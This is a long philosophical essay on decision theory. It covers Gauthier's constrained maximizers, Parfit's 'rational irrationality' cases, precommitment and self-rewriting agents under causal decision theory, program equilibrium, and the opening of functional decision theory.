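The philosopher David Gauthier agreed that a person who can't deceive others does better to become trustworthy. He also argued that keeping a costly promise is rational when the time comes, because the act comes from the disposition that serves the person best. Parfit replied in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. They were arguing about the self-interest theory, but causal decision theory (CDT) has the same implications for someone who cares only about his own welfare. If Gauthier was right, CDT is wrong about what such a person should do.

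### Constrained maximizers

Gauthier states the argument most fully in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, he explained that he wanted to develop moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice, whereas John Rawls had used principles of rational choice as tools for building a theory of justice. Gauthier's argument therefore can't rely on people already caring about fairness.

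In a single prisoner's dilemma, a straightforward maximizer defects, as a selfish causal agent would. A constrained maximizer keeps a fair and mutually beneficial agreement if she expects the other player to keep it too, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximizer. She does this not only to protect her record, since with a partner she trusts she cooperates even in the last round of a series, and keeps her side of a bargain after he has already kept his. An evidential agent would break the bargain once his partner had kept it, just as he refuses to pay the driver once he has reached the city.

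Whether constraint benefits someone depends on how well people recognise each other's dispositions. Gauthier supposed that people are translucent, meaning that others see their dispositions better than chance but make mistakes. In an early article, he argued that a constrained maximizer does better than a straightforward maximizer because only she has some chance of making and carrying out agreements. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) objects that having some chance isn't enough to make her better off, because she will also sometimes trust a cheat.

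The condition in Gauthier's book allows for this. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u′, and mutual non-cooperation is worth a smaller amount, u″. A share r of the people an agent may meet are constrained maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, there is a probability q that he recognises her disposition, she fails to recognise his, and he exploits her. Otherwise neither cooperates.

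A constrained maximizer can then expect

r[pu′ + (1 − p)u″] + (1 − r)(1 − q)u″

and a straightforward maximizer can expect

r[q + (1 − q)u″] + (1 − r)u″

Taking u″ away from both leaves rp(u′ − u″) − (1 − r)qu″ for the constrained maximizer and rq(1 − u″) for the straightforward one. Constraint pays if her remainder is larger than his. Dividing by rq(u′ − u″) gives

p/q > (1 − u″)/(u′ − u″) + (1 − r)u″/[r(u′ − u″)]

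The fraction before the plus sign compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what two cooperators gain by working together. The fraction after it reflects the losses from meeting cheats, which grow as constrained maximizers become rarer. If u′ is 2/3 and u″ is 1/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r:

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
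| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. A constrained maximizer expects about 0.43 and a straightforward one expects 0.40. If p falls to 0.6 and q rises to 0.3, the figures are about 0.38 and 0.43, so the constrained maximizer does worse. Because only the ratio of p to q matters, people who rarely recognise each other can still meet the condition if cheats fool them even less often. But when both probabilities are low, neither type does much better than if nobody ever cooperated.

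Parfit's hitchhiker is a special case of the formula. The driver acts first, so the hitchhiker can't lose anything by being trustworthy with the wrong driver. Setting u″ to 0 makes being exploited no worse than being left out, and the condition becomes p/q > 1/u′. If a free rescue is worth 1 and a rescue with a $1,000 fare is worth 0.999, the driver needs to be only about 1.001 times as likely to take a payer as a non-payer. Gauthier's agents need a much higher ratio because they can lose by cooperating and gain less when cooperation succeeds.

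### When the other person is choosing too

Gauthier's calculation treats r as fixed for the population. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument therefore suits a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. He argues that two rational actors who face each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

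The figures above show the difficulty. Suppose two people each choose a disposition, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2 as before. One person's expected payoffs are:

| | Other chooses constraint | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses constraint | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| She doesn't | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Each player does best to choose whatever the other chooses. Constraint is better for a player only if she thinks the other is more than one-third likely to choose it. If each expects the other to remain a straightforward maximizer, both remain one, and neither has made a mistake. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that, besides good judgement of character, the players need common knowledge of how good each player's judgement is.

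The objection doesn't affect someone like the hitchhiker, who has to deal with drivers whose habits are already settled. But Gauthier wanted to show that rationality alone could take selfish people from universal defection to cooperation, and for that he also needs a reason for them to expect constraint from each other. (In population models, the share of each type instead changes with how well it does.)

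### From the disposition to the act

If the condition holds and the agent can choose her disposition before anyone judges her, CDT tells her to become a constrained maximizer, because the change will cause others to cooperate with her. Gauthier's controversial next step was to claim that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, the choices that come from them must be rational too. Darwall (1986) calls this the Inheritance Principle in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*. MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier thought he had used this principle to justify voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone.

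The self-interest theory doesn't support this principle. According to that theory, a disposition is worth having if it makes your life go better, and an act is rational if it makes your life go better. An irrational act can therefore come from a disposition worth having. One of Parfit's characters, a writer called Kate, cares so much about the quality of her books that she sometimes works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. She is free to, but she would do it only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be even worse for her. According to the self-interest theory, her overwork is irrational, but it would also be irrational for her to rid herself of the desire that causes it.

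Darwall compares Gauthier's view with a familiar position in ethics. A consequentialist thinks that the right act is whichever has the best consequences, but may also think that a good person wouldn't always be disposed to do it. Love and friendship, for example, may depend on people not calculating consequences. Gauthier instead begins with an ideal of the rational person and derives from it which acts are rational. Darwall sees a tension here, because Gauthier also uses the agent's benefit to decide which dispositions the ideal person would have. If benefit is a good standard for dispositions, Gauthier needs to explain why we can't apply it directly to acts.

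### Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery

Parfit tested the principle with a story based on the work of the strategist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a remote house and hears the owner calling the police, who can't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. The robber orders the owner to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. If the owner gives in, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify him. If the owner ignores the threat, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The owner takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He then says that he loves his children, and so asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only leave.

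Taking the drug was rational. But before it wears off, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. On Gauthier's view, these acts are rational because insanity is, for the moment, the best disposition the man can have. Gauthier accepted this, and pointed out that the acts also help convince the robber that the man is insane. Acts with that benefit can be rational on any theory. Parfit therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version the burning and beating do only harm, but they are still rational on Gauthier's view.

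Parfit called such cases "rational irrationality". A causal agent can accept that description, because it is rational to swallow the drug, which has good effects, and irrational to burn the manuscripts, which has bad ones. A defender of Gauthier might answer that a madman isn't really choosing, so we can learn little about promises from his acts.

### Your Fatal Threat

In another of Parfit's cases, the agent is calm and knows what he is doing. Two transparent people live on a desert island. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when this will be worse for him. He makes the other man his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave can free himself only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. He does so, and the bomber can see the change, so there should be no more threats. But the bomber has a lapse and threatens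 to kill them both unless the former slave gives him a coconut.

Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent, when he acquired it, reasonably expected it to make his life go better. Parfit labels this principle (A). The man did expect this, so (A) implies that it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later replaced (A) with principle (B), which requires the agent to still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Once the man hears the fatal threat, he no longer has reason to believe this, so (B) allows him to hand over the coconut.

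Parfit then supposed that the man would have died earlier if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, even if it kills him today, so (B) implies that it is rational to keep the coconut. To make this harder to accept, Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach and will soon free the man if he gives in. Gauthier would have to agree that the man should now get rid of his disposition if he can. But then it is hard to see why acting on the disposition should be rational just because it was useful in the past.

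Principle (C) concerns only the present. It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent has reason to believe that having it now is making his life go better. The threat-ignorer can then rationally give up the coconut, because his disposition has become disastrous. Under (C), it is still rational to act on the temporary insanity in Schelling's case, and Gauthier seemed to accept (C) when he discussed it.

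But (C) does not support keeping promises, as we can see by applying the principles to Parfit's Hitchhiker. Suppose that the hitchhiker made himself trustworthy, reached the city and will never need another lift:

| Principle | Trustworthy hitchhiker in the city | Threat-ignorer whose disposition once saved his life |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Pays | Keeps the coconut and dies |
| (B) | Pays | Keeps the coconut and dies |
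| (C) | Keeps the money | Hands over the coconut |

Parfit argues that Gauthier showed, at most, that trustworthiness benefits us while we are negotiating agreements. If we are negotiating a new agreement when an old promise falls due, trustworthiness may benefit us then too. But if someone can break a promise quickly and secretly, she does better to lose her trustworthiness for just long enough to break it. Principle (B) fits our feelings about promises better, and Parfit grants that it has some appeal there. Its appeal is weaker for threats, where following it would require a man to die out of loyalty to a disposition that no longer helps him.

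Gauthier could reply that a truly trustworthy person is unable to break her promise, and that it can't be rational to do what one can't do. Parfit answers with the example of a threat-ignorer who can't bring himself to hand over the coconut. His inability may excuse him from some criticism, but it doesn't make dying rational. We ordinarily say that someone could have acted otherwise when nothing but his own desires or dispositions stopped him.

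### Would it help to believe that the act is rational?

Gauthier also considered what we should believe about rationality. It may be hard to become disposed to do something you think is irrational, and you might need drugs or hypnosis. If you thought it was rational to keep your promises even when doing so would be worse for you, you could perhaps just decide to keep them. So you might be better off believing Gauthier's theory than the self-interest theory.

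Gauthier first argued from the self-interest theory, which implies that we should do whatever is best for us. He claimed that believing his own theory instead would be better for us, so the self-interest theory implies that we should believe it, and he concluded that his theory is true. Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that this argument doesn't support Gauthier's theory. The two theories contradict each other, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the self-interest theory is false, the fact that it implies we should believe Gauthier's theory is no evidence that Gauthier's theory is true.

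Gauthier then dropped the appeal to the self-interest theory and argued that we will be better off if we accept his view. Parfit replied that this gives us a practical reason to want to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. Gauthier had himself imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. If the demon rewarded the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, people would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false. Different people might also benefit from contradictory beliefs about rationality, which can't all be true.

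Kagan's objection leaves open whether it is rational to keep a promise at a loss. It shows only that the benefits of believing this is rational don't prove that it is. Someone who accepts the self-interest theory can also agree that he should make himself trustworthy, even if he has to change his beliefs to do it. He then can't avoid acting irrationally at some point, because refusing to change would be irrational, and changing would lead him to sometimes keep promises at a loss. Parfit doesn't count this against the theory, since the man in Schelling's case is in the same position.

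### Intentions and retaliation

Gauthier made a similar argument about nuclear deterrence. A country may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, even if retaliating after an attack would be pointless and suicidal. He thought that if forming this intention is rational, so is acting on it when deterrence fails, because we can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis agreed that the intention could be rational but denied that retaliating would be.

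In Parfit's view, a policy of deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate. If deterrence works, nobody retaliates. Someone who becomes trustworthy, however, should expect to keep some promises that it would be better for her to break. Her policy is profitable because other people respond to her disposition, not because she keeps these promises. Parfit calls such acts unwelcome side effects. We can accept a policy and regret its side effects, so we can also call the acts irrational without rejecting the policy.

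This distinction depends on what causes what. The hitchhiker's payment comes too late to cause his rescue, so a causal agent has no reason to treat it as the price of the rescue. One-boxers can object, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the hitchhiker can't reliably be rescued without paying. Parfit could accept this and still deny that paying is rational, just as Kate's overworking can be irrational even though she can't have her passion for her books without sometimes overworking.

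### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen tried to explain how someone could keep a burdensome commitment without drugs, hypnosis or an irresistible habit. In his theory of resolute choice, an agent compares whole plans in advance, adopts the best one and then carries it out because she adopted it, even when she would choose differently if she considered the later choice on its own. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* applies this theory to Gauthier's argument.

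McClennen contrasts this with two other ways of choosing over time. A myopic agent makes a plan without asking whether she will follow it, and drops it when something else looks better. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want later and considers only plans she expects to follow. In the desert, a sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that he won't want to pay, so he rules out the plan of promising and paying. A resolute hitchhiker adopts that plan because he expects it to turn out better than any other, and he pays when he reaches the city. Similarly, a resolute buyer who planned on Monday to refuse the seller's boxes would still refuse them on Tuesday, and wouldn't need to pay $0.20 to avoid the sale.

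If resolute choice is possible, Parfit was wrong to think that a hitchhiker who cares only about his own interests can't decide in the desert to pay. He can decide this because he no longer predicts his later choice by asking only what will then be best for him. This explains how a person could be trustworthy, but a causal theorist will still ask why he should pay once he reaches the city. The plan has already got him out of the desert, and following it now costs him $1,000. If adopting the plan gave him a strong desire to carry it out, paying may have the effects he most prefers, in which case CDT agrees that he should pay. Otherwise, McClennen needs to treat the hitchhiker's having adopted the plan as a reason in itself to pay, and a causal agent doesn't.

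Resolute choice also needs some limit. A man who resolves to ignore every threat, because this is the best policy for a transparent person, will let himself be blown up rather than give up a coconut if he is resolute enough. If he may abandon the plan when it turns out badly, we need a rule for what counts as turning out badly, and the differences between principles (A), (B) and (C) matter again.

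### Gauthier's later view

According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Gauthier had abandoned several key points of his book by 1993 and then rebuilt his theory using McClennen's idea of resoluteness. He also came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point, and that a theory of rational cooperation has to solve an assurance game, in which each player does best to cooperate if and only if the other does. The choice between dispositions in Franssen's criticism has this form when people recognise each other well enough.

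In his later essays, Gauthier rejected the idea that a rational act must maximize the agent's own utility. Hurley, reviewing *Rational Deliberation*, a collection of Gauthier's papers, explains that Gauthier replaced this idea with a standard based on Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would be better off if both cooperated. Gauthier concluded that cooperation is the rational choice if the other player cooperates too. He thought it implausible that fully rational people could forgo benefits that some of them could have enjoyed without making the others worse off.

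Gauthier no longer needed the Inheritance Principle, because on this view the cooperative act is rational in its own right. But he also gave up trying to show a maximizer, by her own standard, that she should keep her agreements. A causal agent can agree that both players would do better by cooperating and still point out that she controls only her own act. Uzan-Milofsky objects that agents who pursue mutual advantage are already impartial to some degree, and that Gauthier therefore builds into his account of rationality the morality he hoped to derive from it.

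Hurley also describes Gauthier's comparison between morality and friendship. A true friend treats some things, such as a friend's illness, as reasons to act. Someone who looks only to her own benefit can't be a true friend or enjoy the benefits of friendship. Gauthier thought the benefits of a moral life are likewise open only to people who act for moral reasons. CDT leaves room for such people, including a hitchhiker who would rather lose $1,000 than break his word. An agent who doesn't value keeping her word may see that she would gain by valuing it, but seeing this doesn't by itself make her value it.

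## Commitment and self-modification before the estimate is made

An agent who sees that she would gain by valuing her word may have time to act on this before anyone judges her. A hitchhiker who is still at home could instruct his bank to pay $1,000 to anyone who brings him back from the desert. He could also practise keeping small promises until breaking one made him uncomfortable, or gradually come to care about keeping them. Each is a precommitment, a step that fixes or constrains a later choice. If he takes such a step before the driver looks at him, it can cause her to trust him, and causal decision theory (CDT) counts that effect like any other.

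### What a commitment is worth

Let B again be the value of the lift and c the fare, and let p and q be the chances that the driver takes a payer and a non-payer. If the commitment costs k, a causal agent makes it when

p(B − c) − qB > k

With his life at stake and a driver who is right 99% of the time, the left side is $979,010, so almost any commitment is worth its cost. A smaller favour justifies spending much less. If the lift is worth $1,500 and the driver is right 80% of the time, a payer expects 0.8 × $500 = $400 and a non-payer expects 0.2 × $1,500 = $300, so he should spend at most $100 on becoming a payer. If he could show her a letter from the bank that she was sure to believe, a payer would expect $500 and the commitment would be worth up to $200. A commitment that others can check is therefore worth more to him than a change in his intentions that they have to judge from his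 face.

The bank's instruction covers one kind of promise, whereas an honest character would also make him keep promises that nobody checks. A causal agent therefore prefers the narrowest commitment that gets him the trust he wants. But he can't leave instructions for dealings he hasn't foreseen, and many people judge general character because they can't inspect particular arrangements, so becoming honest may still serve him better.

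Having the option of not paying hurts the hitchhiker because the driver can tell that he would take it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) raises the puzzle of why he would give something up to remove that option, which can seem strange because a rational agent could simply ignore a bad option.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two meanings of "binding oneself." It could mean having an extra option, like the bank's instruction, that leads straight to the outcome of some plan, or it could mean having the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. Willpower alone doesn't help a causal agent. If his plan agrees with CDT at every step, he would have followed it anyway, and if it doesn't, he can't follow it and still always choose by CDT. A hitchhiker who changes his character must therefore either stop being a causal agent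 or come to care so much about keeping his word that paying has the effects he likes best.

A causal agent also makes different commitments in two problems that she treats alike once she is in them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that before Newcomb's predictor examines her, she can commit to taking one box, and that before any cancer spreads, she can commit to not smoking. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the first commitment is worth up to $979,000 to her. She refuses the second even if it is free, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to the decision. A causal theorist can reply that only the commitments differ, because once she is choosing, the number of boxes she takes doesn't affect the million and smoking doesn't affect the cancer.

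### Rewriting at 7 a.m.

Suppose an agent is a computer program that can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem at noon. The predictor examines its code once, with 99% accuracy, and fills the box accordingly. Let q now be the agent's probability that a predictor who looked at 6 a.m. expected one-boxing. At 7 a.m. a causal agent values its options as follows:

| | Predictor will look at 8 a.m. | Predictor looked at 6 a.m. |
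|---|---|---|
| Becomes a one-boxer | $990,000 | $1,000,000q |
| Remains a two-boxer | $11,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

If the predictor will look at 8 a.m., rewriting causes a favourable estimate and is worth $979,000. If the predictor looked at 6 a.m., rewriting only gives up $1,000. When the predictor puts the money in the box doesn't matter, as long as it relies on what it saw at 6 a.m.

An agent that doesn't know when the predictor examines it should become a one-boxer if it thinks the chance that the examination is still to come is above about 0.1%, because doing so risks $1,000 for a possible gain of $979,000.

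A predictor who looks at 6 a.m. might also foresee the rewriting. Programs that were going to become one-boxers would then usually find the million. But a causal agent at 7 a.m. is in the same position as a person standing in front of the boxes, because the predictor has already estimated the choice it is making. It remains a two-boxer and usually finds the box empty.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example without a predictor. A program will play a single prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation pays each 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. The program can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because both copies will inherit the change,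 raising the program's payoff from 1 to 2. If the program has not changed by time 3, each copy treats the other's move as fixed and would gain 1 by defecting, so neither becomes a cooperator. Their goals are the same as at time 1, but changing one copy no longer changes the other.

### Son of CDT

If the agent at 7 a.m. can write any code it likes, it can write a program that takes one box when the predictor looked after 7 a.m. and both boxes when the predictor looked earlier. In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, and both if the predictor predicted its choice by examining the causal agent that wrote it.

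More generally, Soares and Fallenstein say that a causal agent that can rewrite itself will become one that always does what would have been best according to the causal relations at the time of the rewrite. Suppose an agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m., a predictor examines the successor at 8, and the successor gets a chance to rewrite itself at 9. An ordinary causal agent would regard the examination as past and arrange to take both boxes. The successor leaves its code alone and takes one box, because it still judges its choices by the causal relations at 7 a.m. According to Arbital, any agents it creates will also use 7 a.m. as their reference point.

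Some critics doubt that CDT leads to this particular program. A CDT agent values code only for its expected effects, so the program it writes depends on whom it expects the successor to meet. If another predictor will pay $1,000,000 only to programs that take one box from every predictor, early or late, the exception for early ones costs far more than the $1,000 it earns. If the agent expected large rewards for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet, it would write a program that did that. The dividing line at 7 a.m. follows only if others treat the successor according to how they expect it to deal with them.

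The agent must also be able to write exceptions into its rules. If it can choose only between general rules and expects to meet both early and late predictors, it may accept losing $1,000 with the early ones to gain much more from the late ones.

The exception also defeats itself, because a good enough predictor at 6 a.m. would foresee it and leave the box empty. But this gives a causal agent no reason to omit the exception, since omitting it at 7 a.m. wouldn't put anything in the box. The agent would have a reason if it suspected that it was a simulation the 6 a.m. predictor was running.

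### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. In a program equilibrium, no player could expect a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

A computer can run a program and also compare its text with another program's. Tennenholtz applied this to the prisoner's dilemma by having each player submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein had each described this program earlier.

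With the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's example, a player who chooses among three programs gets:

| Her program | Other checks for a copy | Other always defects | Other always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for a copy | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the other player has submitted the copy-checking program, she gets 2 by submitting it too. If she submits any other program, his program will defect and she gets at most 1. So two copy-checkers are in equilibrium, even though the game has only one round and neither player has a record.

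A causal agent can follow this reasoning without giving up CDT. Her choice of program causes the other program to cooperate, because that program reads hers before it acts. But in Soares and Fallenstein's example, each copy at time 3 is choosing what to do after the copying, and its choice has no effect on the other. Her reasoning also depends on the computer running the same file it showed to the other program. If she could replace her file after the comparison, she would submit the copy-checker and then switch to a program that defects.

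But CDT doesn't guarantee cooperation here. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that for any equilibrium of the original game, programs that always make those moves are also in equilibrium. So two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. A causal agent who expects the other player to submit such a program neither gains nor loses by submitting a copy-checker.

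Tennenholtz's programs can also enforce unequal bargains. He proved that they can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary, provided each gets at least as much as he could secure if the others tried to minimize his payoff. Suppose the agreed programs make her always cooperate and him cooperate with a probability of 60%. She expects 1.2 and he expects 2.4. If she submits anything else, his program defects and she gets at most 1, so she does better by accepting, even though he expects twice as much as she does.

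Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Robust program equilibrium* that checking for an exact copy is also fragile, because if two programmers have the same idea but write it differently, their programs will defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that avoid this. One kind cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Another cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two programs of the second kind meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates by chance and the rest copy it. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 runs on average.

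Against the simulating program, always defecting has an expected payoff of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, while always cooperating yields 2. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better reply whenever ε is below one half. A player who faces the simulating program therefore only needs to submit a program that will cooperate, not one that matches its text. This is closer to what a trustworthy person offers a good judge of character.

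### Retro blackmail

In program equilibrium, each player has a choice before anyone reads her code. Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail story to show what can happen when an agent gets the chance to change itself after someone has obtained its code.

A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market, and a researcher can predict its behavior perfectly from its source code. He can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the system $50 million, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because he doesn't release the virus against it.

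Under CDT, the system should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the researcher takes its code. He will then read the commitment and give up the plan. In the case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself only after he has obtained its original source code, but before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows about this chance and accounts for it in his prediction.

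Let r be the system's probability that he will release the virus. His decision depends on the old code, which the system can no longer change. By the system's causal calculation, its expected loss is $100r million if it stays willing to pay and $150r million if it binds itself to refuse. Refusal therefore seems to cost an extra $50r million, so the system leaves itself unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein add that a causal agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to stop someone else from binding it to refuse.

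The successor that a causal agent writes for itself is no better protected, since it also treats predictions based on older code as fixed. Seeing the danger before the researcher has the code wouldn't help the agent either if he is going to take an archived copy of the original, because rewriting the current version wouldn't change the archive. The programmers could have prevented the blackmail by writing the original to refuse, and CDT would have recommended this to them, because their choice affects what the researcher reads.

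The blackmail works only if the system cannot show the blackmailer how it has modified itself. If it could send him proof of a binding refusal before he decided, a causal agent would do so, because the proof would cause him to drop the plan. A cautious blackmailer has some reason to look at such proof, since he loses $150 million if he is wrong about the system. Soares and Fallenstein avoid this problem by assuming that he can predict everything he needs from the original code. Few real blackmailers could, so the case is better evidence about the principle than about how often causal agents would be blackmailed in this way.

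### Does CDT recommend its own replacement?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. Under CDT, however, an agent who expects to meet predictors should stop following CDT in future cases but keep following it in cases that have already begun. They accept that a theory may deserve credit for recognising its flaws, but they don't think such a theory can be the right account of rational choice.

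They report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this inconsistency over time as rational. On this view, an agent who follows CDT applies the same standard before and after the prediction, but reaches different conclusions because her acts have different effects at the two times. Parfit defended the self-interest theory in much the same way. But this reply works less well for the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale, since the seller makes no prediction between the two days.

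Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, defends CDT against a different charge of inconsistency. He proposes that a rational agent's present desire for something should equal the desire she expects to have for it later:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Here Des₁ and Des₂ measure how desirable X is to her at an earlier and a later time, and E₁ is her expectation at the earlier time. He relies only on the weaker principle that merely learning new evidence shouldn't cause violations of this equation. An evidential agent violates the weaker principle in Newcomb's problem, because she prefers taking one box but knows she would prefer taking both after looking inside.

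A causal agent avoids this. New evidence can change her probabilities for the dependency hypotheses, but she expects no change on average. If each hypothesis settles what every act would lead to, or at least the chances of each result, her expected values for the acts don't shift in a foreseeable direction either. This helps Burgess and Joyce up to a point. The agent who wants to bind herself at 7 a.m. doesn't expect to learn something by noon that will reverse her view of what the noon choice causes. But she would still pay to stop herself from making a choice at noon that will then be rational under CDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares find unacceptable.

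Evidential decision theory (EDT) can also make an agent want to commit herself in advance. In Arntzenius's example, Mary bets on a series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. A winning bet pays more on the Red Sox and a losing bet costs less, so an evidential agent backs them whichever announcement she hears. She loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal agent backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents. *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) objects that the example is subtly incoherent. If it is coherent, then before hearing the first announcement, an evidential agent would gladly commit herself to backing the Yankees.

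### Blaming the lack of commitment

Since both theories can leave agents wishing they had bound themselves, one might blame the agents' losses on not having had the chance to do so. Arntzenius had earlier suggested this with Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory.

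The main example in "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" involves no prediction. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. She values each piece by its size, and the whole apple at 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which she values at −10. Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many others, so she takes each of them and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

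Meacham argues that the Binding Principle helps EDT more than it helps CDT. An evidential agent who can bind herself will back the Yankees and, before looking into transparent boxes, will commit to taking only one. But if a predictor makes its estimate before a causal agent is born, nothing she does can affect it, so she never has a reason to bind herself to one box, and she takes both, which usually gets her $1,000.

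He also rejects the principle itself. If a theory leads an agent to disaster in one situation, it is no defence to say that she would have done well in another where she had more options. He compares this defence to excusing a theory's bad results because the agent had no coin to toss. The excuse is weaker because some theories do not fail without the extra option. Meacham describes rules under which Eve may stop in time without binding herself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* likewise argues that, when predictors are involved, an agent who acts as she would ideally have committed herself to act can get the same results without the chance to commit.

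## Functional decision theory and its critics

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to give an agent the benefits of commitments she never had the chance to make. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she asks what would happen if she performed a particular act. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should ask what would happen if her decision procedure, the method she uses to get from beliefs and goals to a choice, had a particular output. The two questions can have different answers when something else runs the same procedure or contains an accurate model of it.

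### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other and they may have different designs. They agree because both displays depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. An occasional malfunction weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it.

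Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the local calculator shows, what she writes depends on the sum through the display. Coincidence doesn't count as dependence. Calculators in Paris and Tokyo may both be pink, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent runs her decision procedure when she chooses, and the predictor has already worked through a model of it, so FDT recommends one-boxing. FDT still permits smoking when a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

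FDT also differs from evidential decision theory (EDT), which counts every correlation between an act and the world. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes a case called XOR Blackmail, in which a woman hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that she has no termites. But people who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse, and they lose $1,000 whenever they don't have termites. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, since the termites don't depend on her act or on her decision procedure.

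### The formal rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories in the same notation. CDT selects the act a that maximizes

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and FDT selects the a that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is her probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets one variable and recalculates only what lies downstream of it. In CDT that variable is her physical act, and the arrows in G stand for causation. In FDT the variable is the output of her decision procedure given P, G and x, and G also has arrows from that output to everything else that runs or models the procedure.

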